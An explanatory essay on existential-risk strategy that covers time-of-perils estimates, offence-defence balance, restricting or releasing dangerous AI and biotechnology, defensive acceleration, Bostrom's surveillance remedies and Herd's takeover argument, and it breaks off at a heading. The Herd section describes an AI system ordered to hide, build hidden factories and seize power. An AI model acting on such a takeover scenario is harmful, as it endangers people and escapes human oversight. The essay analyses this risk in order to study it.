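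Adding a second perilous period lowers the value of the measure by only about a fifth. Further catastrophes therefore reduce that value much less if they come in a few dangerous periods separated by safe ones than if the danger is permanent. A civilisation that expects another crisis in 600 years would still gain a good deal by surviving this one.

Judging by the table, a scenario with a tiny probability can dominate the overall estimate even though every scenario gives a finite value. A one-in-a-million chance of a single perilous period with cubic growth contributes about 0.05 of a year, over a hundred times the measure's value when risk and value are both constant. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* concludes from the finite values that such a scenario cannot dominate.

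The values are finite because the risk never falls below a fixed level. A reader of the Rethink Priorities report pointed out that this floor, 1 in 10,000 a year after the perilous period, leaves only about a 1 in 10^43 chance of surviving another million years, so the model practically rules out a very long-lived civilisation by assumption. Muñoz Morán replied that the floor might also be too low, since it implies a 99 per cent chance of surviving each century. Another reader cited a guess by the researcher Carl Shulman that the long-run risk is one in a million per century. In Thorstad's model with two perilous centuries, that would make a 10 per cent cut in the present century's risk worth 16,000 centuries.

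### Replies to Thorstad

In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) put this question to supporters of longtermism, the view that the best actions today are those that most benefit the far future. One pointed to Shulman, who had argued in reply to *The discount rate is not zero* that civilisation could become robust. Even a modest chance that Shulman is right makes averting one catastrophe worth many centuries of survival.

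Thorstad has heard versions of this reply to several of his arguments and thinks they cannot all succeed together. Longtermists might claim that their projects are 15 orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. If they accept a one in 10^8 chance of being right about future population and a one in 10^9 chance of being right about the time of perils, they give up 17 orders of magnitude and lose their advantage. Thorstad is right to warn against considering each concession separately. But his objections show that the arguments for the time of perils are inconclusive, which is no reason to put its chance as low as one in 10^9. If longtermists put it at 10 per cent, they give up only one order of magnitude on that assumption.

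In another reply, a reader quoted a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Tarsney allows for uncertainty about both growth and risk, and finds that longtermism does well for people who simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, its advantage depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, which many people are unwilling to base decisions on.

Small risks add up over long periods, as Thorstad stresses, but the expected future can still be enormous. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* uses the example of a 0.001 per cent risk every thousand years. A civilisation facing that risk would almost certainly not last a billion years, but it would last 100 million years on average.

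Replying to a different paper of Thorstad's, Trammell argued that the case for longtermism doesn't depend on an enormous future. Even on fairly low estimates of the future's value, Trammell said, a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as the best charities do in the short term. One reader answered that if AI may soon end civilisation, watching for asteroids protects a much shorter future. Thorstad makes the same point, and its strength depends on whether the danger from AI is temporary.

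Vasco Grilo, another participant, doubted that preventing extinction in the near future does much for lasting safety. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026. If he is right, a planner should prefer measures that keep working.

Thorstad calculates that cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is a constant 20 per cent, halving it permanently is worth five centuries, while removing all of this century's risk is worth one. For the planner who thinks risks of 20 and 0.2 per cent are equally likely, a permanent halving is worth 252.5 centuries, because it doubles the length of the future in both worlds.

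Thorstad finds it implausible that institutions founded today could keep reducing the risk for millions of years, and Muñoz Morán doubts that many measures would last longer than 50 years. But 50 years can be long enough if the danger is temporary. In the scenario with one perilous period and constant value, extending a measure from 5 to 50 years makes it about ten times as valuable, while extending it from 50 to 500 years only slightly more than doubles its value. A measure that lasts 2,000 years is worth more if there are two perilous periods instead of one, because it also protects people during the second.

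## Should dangerous technology be restricted, or defences speeded up?

Suppose a laboratory works out how to alter a common virus so that existing vaccines fail. It should probably publish the finding if vaccine-makers can use it sooner than attackers can, but it should keep the finding secret if attackers will benefit first and no vaccine will catch up. People who agree about the value of survival can therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree about the offence–defence balance.

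For dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments let defence-dominant ones spread widely but restrict those that are both offence-dominant and capable of catastrophe. This rule does not cover technologies whose offence-defence balance is unknown.

Much of the argument over AI is about which half of the rule applies. Supporters of a hands-off approach want companies to keep releasing the weights of advanced models (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) because they think AI favours defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, so governments should keep terrorists from getting models that could help them engineer weapons of mass destruction. It recommends tracking advanced chips, guarding weights against theft, and building safeguards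 that block malicious requests.

The rule is harder to apply to a tool with many targets, because once the tool is public, nobody can confine it to some of them. Google updates its Chrome browser often, so an AI system that finds flaws in Chrome may mostly help defenders. The same system may mostly help attackers against a water plant that runs old software and cannot stop to install a patch.

### When to publish dangerous knowledge

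In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) had already asked when publishing research reduces misuse. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

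Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many more people would look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it would spread. The answers to the last two questions explain much of the difference between fields.

| Knowledge | Effective defence | How easily the defence spreads |
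|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often within weeks | Easily, through automatic updates |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes none (HIV had no vaccine when they wrote) | Depends on the treatment |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replacing the whole lock system | Slowly, because people have to change locks by hand |
| How to enrich uranium | None that is adequate against nuclear bombs | A centrifuge design does not help anyone build a bunker |

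Their favourable view of publishing software flaws depends on users installing patches promptly. The 2026 attacks on people who had not yet installed them weaken that view.

Publishing a discovery most helps attackers who can apply it but could not have made it themselves. The most capable attackers would have made it anyway, and the least capable cannot use it. A published defence can help attackers too. The developers of Grover, an AI system that writes fake news, found that when they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

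Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should decide whether to publish by asking what they would want their whole field to do. They reject the argument, which researchers often make, that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to, that shared expectation causes the harm. This approach works for people who might follow a common rule, but a hostile government's laboratory will not follow one.

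Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. The framework deliberately leaves out the other benefits of open science, so research that would increase misuse may still be worth publishing.

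### Who a restriction delays

Withholding a technology delays only the people who have no other way to get it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for AI systems. In the baseline scenario, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies take 1.05 years on average to steal, copy or build an adequate substitute for a restricted model. Ordinary defenders take 1.43 years because they have fewer resources and will not steal.

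If acquisition times follow an exponential distribution, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute after one year. Releasing the model at the start would give everyone access, so after a year access would be 39 percentage points higher among adversaries and 50 points higher among defenders than without the release. But it would be nearly 100 points higher among opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model.

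The case for restriction therefore depends on which attackers are most dangerous. If the main threat is spying by well-funded states, restriction may hinder defenders more than spies. If one careless or malicious person could start a pandemic, keeping the technology from opportunists matters far more. In Commey's model, each of four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions. The results depend strongly on the range of assumptions considered, so the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

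Some evidence suggests that restrictions on a single AI model do not stay effective for long. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that a second company's model scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that restrictions give defenders more time, but less than participants in the policy debate assume.

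Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why such leads are temporary in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can build a system with a given ability, but the biggest spenders can also build better ones. Leading developers will therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first and may be able to use their stronger models to prepare defences before weaker models with those abilities spread. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may fail in biotechnology, where even a superior model might not overcome the attackers' advantage.

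OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" for computer security. Such a window helps only if defenders install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The table uses Commey's average of 1.05 years as the time adversaries take to find a substitute, and invented figures for the defenders.

| Average time defenders need | Length of the window | Chance that defenders are ready first |
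|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 64% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 93% |

Doubling the window helps much less here than speeding up the defenders. Even an unlimited window would give the slower defenders only a 68 per cent chance, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which urges a worldwide surge in protection. A hospital that never installs the patches gains nothing from the window, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the favourable results for well-funded defence assume that companies invest in it.

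### The case for defensive acceleration

If restrictions only delay dangerous technology, people need to use the delay to prepare. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, advocates defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies so that defence outpaces attack. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that slowing technology in general delays the large benefits of economic growth and gives an advantage to whoever secretly carries on. He accepts that restrictions can work for a while, as those on nuclear weapons have so far, but doubts that they can work for ever.

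Buterin describes an imaginary outbreak in 2042. The day after scientists sequence the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Filters in buildings have already cut transmission heavily, and 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak ends within two months, even though nobody stopped the virus from being made and most people changed their behaviour very little. Buterin also wants defences that do not depend on a powerful central authority, because such an authority could itself become dangerous.

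*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, similarly recommends germ-killing lamps, stocks of protective equipment and systems for tracking new pathogens. They want these in place as soon as possible because they expect AI to compress a century of invention into a decade. They also describe weapons with no comparable defence in sight. A drone the size of a large beetle could carry explosives or poison, and one large aircraft hangar could hold enough to kill everyone on Earth. At present, building a swarm costs much less than protecting people from one.

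The main worry about defensive acceleration in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is that it could make it safe for everyone to have advanced AI only if defences worked against every weapon of mass destruction, which the paper calls "a very strong requirement". The paper concedes that the approach may still avoid some risks, but it favours having governments build and eventually use an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere.

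Like defensive acceleration, restrictions have to work everywhere, so anyone who rejects defensive acceleration for that reason should apply the same standard to restrictions, including a halt to development. If twenty companies and governments have a dangerous technology, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of letting it escape, the chance that it stays contained for ten years is less than 2 per cent. Lowering each holder's risk to 0.1 per cent a year raises that chance to 82 per cent. *Superintelligence Strategy* doubts that a voluntary halt to AI development would last, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt.

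Buterin's critics in AI safety objected instead that defences might be ready in fifty years but superintelligent AI might arrive in six, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his original proposal and suggested two responses. The first is legal liability for harm, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks and uses in an attack. This would give companies everywhere a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

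Buterin's second proposal, for use if liability proves too weak, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The permit would cover all chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He regards this as a stopgap because he expects anything possible on a supercomputer to be possible on a laptop about five years later.

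The cut is roughly the right size for its intended length. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls to about a third each year. If that continued during the pause, better methods would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about two years and a 99 per cent cut in about four. The best-known advocate of defensive acceleration accepts a severe restriction if it is brief and applies to everyone.

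### A wall that invites an attack

Some defences can make an attack more likely. The Course Correct objects to "naive defensive acceleration", the idea that safety comes mainly from speeding up defensive technology. It argues that whether a technology is defensive depends on who is attacking whom, and for what.

The essay imagines three rival countries, one with plains, one with mountains and one with long coasts. The mountain country is easier to defend against an invader who wants half its land than against one who wants all of it, so slightly better defences might lead the invader to try to take all of it.

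The balance between these two countries starts at 3:1 when the plains country attacks and 1:6 when the mountain country does, which gives a compound balance of 1:2. The plains country then builds a wall along its borders, which improves the 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1. The essay concludes that both countries now have reason to defend rather than attack.

But the coastal country has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon. It has never used it against the plains country, because the disease would spread back to its own people and it cannot afford to protect them. The wall would now stop the disease from spreading back. In the essay's example, this changes the compound balance between those two countries to 1:50. The geometric mean of 3:1 and 1:50 is about 1:4, so the three-country system favours offence even though the wall worked as its builders intended.

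The story is persuasive, but a compound balance that favours defence does not guarantee that both sides would rather defend. For example, the original figures are consistent with the plains country needing $3 billion to attack and $6 billion to defend itself, while the mountain country needs $1 billion for either. If the wall raises the mountain country's cost of attacking to $6 billion, the compound balance rises to 3:1, as in the essay, but the plains country still needs less money to attack than to defend itself.

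Averaging is also misleading. If the plains country had three more rivals, each with a compound balance of 3:1, the geometric mean would be about 1.1:1 and would favour defence, even though the coastal country's weapon would be just as deadly. The essay says that nobody has settled how to combine the balances. It suggests that a single conflict past some threshold might be what matters, which is a better measure for survival than any average.

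This argument doesn't rule out defensive acceleration in general. The wall did harm because it protected the coastal country from its own weapon but left the plains country exposed. Air filters in the plains country would have made the weapon less effective without giving the coastal country a new reason to use it. The compound balance also matters much less when the attacker is a lone terrorist, who has no territory to invade. According to the essay, the defenders are easy to identify in such cases, and some defensive acceleration is very promising, especially in biotechnology.

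The essay's objection is strongest when the possible attackers are powerful states. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* says the goal is to push the balance towards defence, whichever side it favours now. The wall example shows that a government can do this against one enemy while making attack easier for another. The essay suggests that an alliance with the coastal country might have been simpler, and says that people worried about catastrophe neglect diplomacy and political institutions in favour of invention.

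### Defences that help attackers

Missile defence is a clear case of protection that makes attack easier. Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear missiles and its rival has a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles. If the country fires them all, 100 get through, so the shield offers little protection against a full attack. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 950 of the missiles on the ground, only 5 of the remaining 50 get through, so the shield is much more useful to a country that starts the war.

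The prospect of new defences can create danger before anyone finishes building them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a leading military power might strike early if it expected its rivals to develop effective missile defences soon.

A vaccine can also enable an attack if one government keeps it secret, because that government could protect its own people and then release the disease abroad. Sharing the vaccine with every country would remove the advantage, because the disease would no longer harm the intended victims.

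Tools that find software flaws help attackers as directly as defenders, so sharing them doesn't solve the problem. Research on how viruses might evade vaccines has the same drawback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still an open question how to steer the balance towards safety.

Air filters, masks and germ-killing lamps are much safer to spread because they do not help anyone make a pathogen. They could still embolden a government if only its own citizens had them, so richer countries have a security reason to help other countries get them. A software patch is also safer to distribute than the tool that found the flaw, although attackers can learn from the patch too.

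A planner could ask what would happen if the most dangerous rival got the same technology. Air filters would make the rival's people safer without endangering anyone else. The danger from a flaw-finding tool would depend on how quickly everyone else could make repairs, so it makes sense to give defenders the tool first. A missile shield could leave the rival free to attack, which is a reason to negotiate limits before building one.

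### Four policies and the cost of being wrong

Screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater and filtering indoor air are useful whether or not defence can win. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, although it expresses doubt that defence can win everywhere, says monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at small cost. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, 2026) combines screening and other preventive measures with detection, identification of the attacker, emergency response and resilience.

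Such measures do not settle whether the public should have the technology itself. A government might have to choose among four policies for a powerful biological design tool. The table gives invented chances of surviving the century. The loss from a wrong choice is the difference in percentage points from the best policy for that case.

| Policy | Survival if offence-dominant | Cost of error | Survival if defence-dominant | Cost of error |
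|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the tool and do nothing else | 20% | 40 points | 85% | 10 points |
| Restrict it permanently | 60% | 0 | 80% | 15 points |
| Release it and speed up defences | 25% | 35 points | 95% | 0 |
| Restrict it temporarily while speeding up defences | 55% | 5 points | 92% | 3 points |

Releasing the tool and speeding up defences is better than releasing it alone, whichever case holds. Temporary restriction is not the best policy in either column, but it has the highest mixed estimate when the probability that offence dominates is between about 9 and 71 per cent. Releasing the tool and speeding up defences is best below that range, and permanent restriction is best above it.

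The advantage of temporary restriction depends on defenders being able to use the tool while the public cannot. If the restriction delayed defenders so much that survival in the defence-dominant case fell from 92 to 80 per cent, permanent restriction would do at least as well in both cases. The choice between them could therefore depend on who is delayed, the question Commey raises.

If the two cases are equally likely, the estimated chance of survival under temporary restriction averages 73.5 per cent. If the government could learn for certain which case holds before choosing, the average would rise by 4 percentage points to 77.5 per cent (halfway between 60 and 95).

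Real research is less reliable. A study that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time in either case would raise the chance of survival by only 0.8 percentage points, because temporary restriction already does fairly well in both cases. If the government had to choose between permanent restriction and release with better defences, the same study would raise the chance by 2.5 points, and certainty would raise it by 7.5. If waiting for the study lowered the chance of survival by 1 point, waiting would be worthwhile only for a government that could not choose temporary restriction.

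The study has to come before a release, because nobody can recall copies of a tool that people have already downloaded. If a government releases the tool with better defences and then discovers that offence dominates, the chance of survival is 25 per cent instead of 60 per cent. If it restricts the tool and then discovers that defence dominates, it can still release it, and loses only the benefits of an earlier release.

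Waiting can also make restricting a dangerous tool largely ineffective, because more people can build their own as costs fall. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise governments to watch for strongly offence-dominant capabilities and develop ways of restricting them in advance. A government can prepare to track chips or screen customers before it knows whether it will need to, which keeps restriction possible while the research continues.

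## Does survival require a single power able to stop attackers?

Suppose that anyone with some training could make a weapon that kills everyone, and that no defence against it existed. A ban on the weapon would protect nobody if a single country ignored it. Humanity would survive only if somebody stopped every attempt to use it. Some people conclude that the world needs one power strong enough to stop attackers everywhere.

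Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them makes one attempt and the police stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, the chance that none succeeds is about 0.03 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000.

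This is an argument for extremely good policing, which need not come from a single power. About 195 states could each police their own territory. But attackers would need only one lax state, and if each state independently had a 99 per cent chance of running a reliable system, the chance that all 195 did would be 14 per cent. The case for a single power is that somebody has to be able to compel the few remaining states to run reliable systems.

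The argument is much weaker if any working defence exists. If air filters keep a pathogen from spreading, the police can miss an attack without everyone dying.

### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom reaches his two remedies by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails when other scientists can make the same discovery. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere, as glass, metal and batteries are in his story about easy nuclear bombs. Developing protective technologies before destructive ones gives people more time, but it can't solve the problem if attackers have a permanent advantage.

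Bostrom's first remedy is preventive policing that can intercept almost anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

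Even very accurate software would raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for each of the 8,000 real plotters. Bostrom expects that once attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To keep to that ratio, the software could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000.

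Police cannot stop their own government from starting a war. Better surveillance at home might make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. Bostrom's second remedy is therefore global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous disputes between states. A global institution could prohibit a weapon and send inspectors, or keep its own nuclear arsenal to deter violations. It could also force a state to monitor its citizens, even if that state's constitution protects their privacy.

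Neither remedy strictly requires a world government. A treaty organisation with real powers might be enough, or, in theory, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. Bostrom's argument supports only the powers needed to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to keep disputes between states from devastating civilisation.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a clear threat before creating these powers. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with the fear of nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. With a new biological weapon, there might be only hours or days of warning. One option is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use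 might reduce that danger. He also suggests that a system built carefully in advance could keep governments from building a worse one in a panic.

Bostrom offers one reason for stronger policing and governance, and its weight is roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable. He deliberately says little about the reasons against and gives no overall verdict. He thinks it might be prudent to start with narrower steps, such as background checks on the staff of certain laboratories.

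### When the protector is the danger

A world government could itself cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom notes that if a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. No neighbouring state would be left to take in refugees or show that another system worked better.

Governments have also been among the worst mass killers in history. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's, both without modern surveillance. A regime responsible for stopping every attack would have to stay in power for centuries. That would give it a reason to crush its opponents and to suppress any invention that might strengthen them, including some that would have protected people. It would also have a reason to develop dangerous weapons for its own use. And it might not use its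 power well, just as many governments today subsidise fossil fuels when they could tax pollution.

An invented example compares the risk of tyranny with the risk of attack. Suppose, as before, that the hazard rate from attacks is 1 per cent a year if offence dominates and 0.01 per cent if defence does. A single world power would cut either rate by nine-tenths, but would have a 0.3 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. The table shows the chance of avoiding both disasters.

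| Period | Case | No single power | Single power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Offence-dominant | 37% | 67% |
| 100 years | Defence-dominant | 99% | 74% |
| 1,000 years | Offence-dominant | 0.004% | 2% |
| 1,000 years | Defence-dominant | 90% | 5% |

Over a century, the single power improves the odds if offence is more than about 45 per cent likely to dominate. Over a thousand years, that threshold rises to about 98 per cent because the risk of tyranny accumulates over time. On these figures, a single power could be worth having temporarily while people develop defences, provided it then gave up its power. A permanent one would probably not be worth having unless the yearly risk of tyranny fell a great deal.

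### Many owners of advanced AI

A similar dispute has arisen over AI. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that humanity could still be in great danger even if researchers learn to build AI systems that match people's general abilities and reliably follow their owners' orders. The first owner probably wouldn't stop everyone else from building such systems, because sabotage might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try. More and more people would then own systems that can improve themselves. Eventually one owner would order a system to hide, build automated factories underground or in space, and take over. Herd thinks the first to attack without restraint would probably win.

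Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. This game has a single round, so nobody can punish the attacker afterwards.

The chance of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. Nine states have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war. If each of nine owners had a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, the chance of a century without an attack would be 41 per cent. With 100 such owners, it would be less than 0.01 per cent. After discussing the essay with readers, Herd concluded that a handful of governments with such systems might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. Herd hopes the first owners will see the danger, ban further development worldwide, and share the benefits of their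 own systems so that other governments accept the ban.

One reader saw a contradiction in the argument, because a first attacker who wins and can keep new rivals from appearing has done what Herd expects the first owner to find too difficult. Someone replied that such an attack could succeed and still be difficult and bloody. That removes the contradiction but makes attacking less tempting, since an owner who expects a bloody and uncertain war has a reason to hold back.

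Other readers doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biology. One argued that each new nuclear power also strengthens the alliance that an aggressor would face, so having more nuclear powers might make everyone more careful. For 100 nuclear powers to be as safe as nine, each would have to be about one-eleventh as likely to attack.

Hidden factories matter most if an attacker can grow faster than everyone else. Suppose an attacker starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources. If both sides double their resources every six months, the attacker never catches up. If the attacker ignores laws and safety rules and doubles every three months, it catches up after about five years. If the defenders have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the factories, the attacker has only about a 5 per cent chance of staying hidden that long. But Herd expects that a new kind of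 weapon could be enough, in which case the attacker wouldn't need to catch up.

Detection can deter attackers as well as expose them. A plot has to stay secret at every stage, so one with 20 stages and a 10 per cent chance of discovery at each has a 12 per cent chance of staying secret to the end. An attacker who weighed those odds would go ahead only if the gain from success were more than seven times the loss from failure. Large plots also involve many people who might talk, although an AI system could replace most of them.

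Defenders could also use their own AI systems to protect computer networks, laboratories and weapons. These systems would have to obey the law while an attacker's systems could break it, but defenders would have money, public trust and the help of governments. Even several layers of such protection would be no use against an attacker who could win in one domain alone, for example by releasing a pathogen.

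These arguments rest on different assumptions about whether defenders could survive a first strike and whether they would know who was responsible.

| Argument | Do defenders survive a first strike? | Can they identify the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| A single power must stop every attempt | No | They have to do so before the attack |
| The first attacker wins (Herd) | Probably not | Not in time, if the attacker hides well |
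| Nuclear deterrence | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Yes |
| Detection deters attackers | Yes, or they find the plot first | Usually |
| AI systems defend in layers | Yes, unless one domain decides everything | Useful, but not essential |

Deterrence requires that the victim of an attack can retaliate and can identify the attacker. Nuclear missiles meet both conditions, because submarines can survive an attack and radar shows where the missiles came from. An engineered virus might meet neither. It could appear in several cities at once with nothing to show who released it. Many powers could therefore deter each other from using missiles and still need a shared way to prevent biological attacks, though this might require much less than a world government.

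### When easier conquest leaves states better off

Conquest has often replaced many powers with one. Most scholars have thought that states are worse off when conquest is easy. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, use a mathematical model to argue that this is only partly true. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when neither offence nor defence has much of one. When offence has a large advantage, states do somewhat better than in the worst case.

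Two identical states repeatedly choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. The loser of a war disappears. The winner takes its territory and never has to spend money on arms again. If the attacker has arms A and the defender has arms D, the attacker's chance of winning is

mA / (mA + D)

where m measures the attacker's advantage. With equal arms, the attacker wins 25 per cent of the time if m is one-third, 50 per cent if m is 1 and 75 per cent if m is 3.

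When m is low, a small army is enough to deter an attack. As m rises, each state needs a larger army to stay safe, until fighting one decisive war looks better than paying for deterrence for ever. Once offence has the advantage, raising m further makes war cheaper. States build smaller armies, because striking first matters more than numbers, and wars also get shorter. Each military operation has a 1/(m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate, so a war takes (m + 1)/m operations on average. That is 11 operations if defence has a ten-to-one advantage, 2 if the sides are even, and 1.1 if offence has a ten-to-one advantage. (The paper's cost formula has this fraction upside down, but its discussion fits the version given here.)

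Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where siege cannon helped a few warlords end more than a century of civil war and begin a long peace. They stress that a voluntary federation would bring the same benefits without a war, and that their results do not support conquering the whole world. They also warn that leaders have often expected a quick victory and instead fought wars of attrition that lasted years, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

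The U-shape depends on the winner being better off than it would have been at peace. If even a certain victory would leave the winner worse off, neither state attacks, however large the offensive advantage. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may have made it true for much of the world. A war that killed everyone would easily meet the condition. In the model, this would guarantee peace, but the model leaves out accidental wars and attackers who are willing to die.

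In the model, conquest also brings safety because it removes the only other possible attacker. It would give much less protection against individuals who can make a lethal virus, since they would still be there under the new government.

Wars of conquest could cause human extinction. Suppose nine nuclear powers fought eight wars until only one was left, and each war had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have a 66 per cent chance of surviving all eight. If the nine powers instead stayed at peace with a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction each year, humanity's chance of survival would take 82 years to fall to 66 per cent. Even if the resulting world state were perfectly safe, conquest would therefore improve the odds of survival only over periods longer than 82 years.

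### Believing that attack is easy

Leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe about the balance, and they can be wrong. Suppose two equally armed states each value victory at 100, peace at 80 and defeat at zero. If m is really 1, each side has an even chance of winning whoever strikes first, so neither gains by starting a war. But if the leaders wrongly believe that m is 3, they expect a 75 per cent chance of winning if they strike first, 25 per cent if the other side does, and 50 per cent if both attack at once. Attacking then makes sense if they think the chance that the other side will attack is more than one in six.

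In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) compared the real and perceived balance in Europe with how often the great powers fought. He uses "offence-dominant" to mean only that conquest was easier than usual, since it is almost never easier than defence.

| Period | Side that conditions favoured | Side that leaders thought they favoured | Amount of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither | Neither | Medium |
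| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

War correlates more closely with beliefs about whether offence or defence has the advantage than with the actual balance. But those beliefs differed from reality in only one period, so the evidence that they matter more rests largely on the First World War. Before 1914, generals persuaded governments and the public that a rapid offensive would win the next war, although machine guns, barbed wire and trenches favoured defence. In the crisis of July 1914, Russia and France mobilised early because they feared being caught unprepared. Germany and Austria had provoked the crisis partly because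 they thought they were losing their chance to win.

Van Evera assigned the ratings in the table himself and describes some of his data as "rather sketchy". The political scientist James Fearon objected that easy conquest should make states more cautious, because losing a war would then mean losing everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few leaders who reasoned that way.

Thinking attackers are weaker than they are can also be dangerous. In the late 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated how strong attackers had become, so German expansion alarmed them less than it should have and they did too little to stop it.

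Van Evera's account of 1914 suggests another risk in trying to create a single power. A government that believed humanity could survive only under one power might try to become that power. Its rivals would then have a reason to attack before it grew too strong to resist, even if good defences could have kept them all safe.

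## Would settling other stars make survival secure?

If people cannot trust a single world power to stop attackers, they could try spreading out. An asteroid or a nuclear winter that ruins one planet leaves the others unharmed. Suppose each settled planet has a 10 per cent chance of losing its civilisation in any century, the disasters are independent, and survivors can resettle the planets that fail. The chance that every planet fails in the same century is 1 per cent with two planets and one in a million with six. Each extra planet divides the risk by ten, so, as Ord notes, the number of planets needs to grow only with the logarithm of time for humanity to have some chance of lasting indefinitely.

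*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* argues that nature will eventually end humanity if everyone stays on Earth. It cites a rough estimate that the chance of an asteroid impact causing extinction is one in 100 million per year.

### The case for isolation

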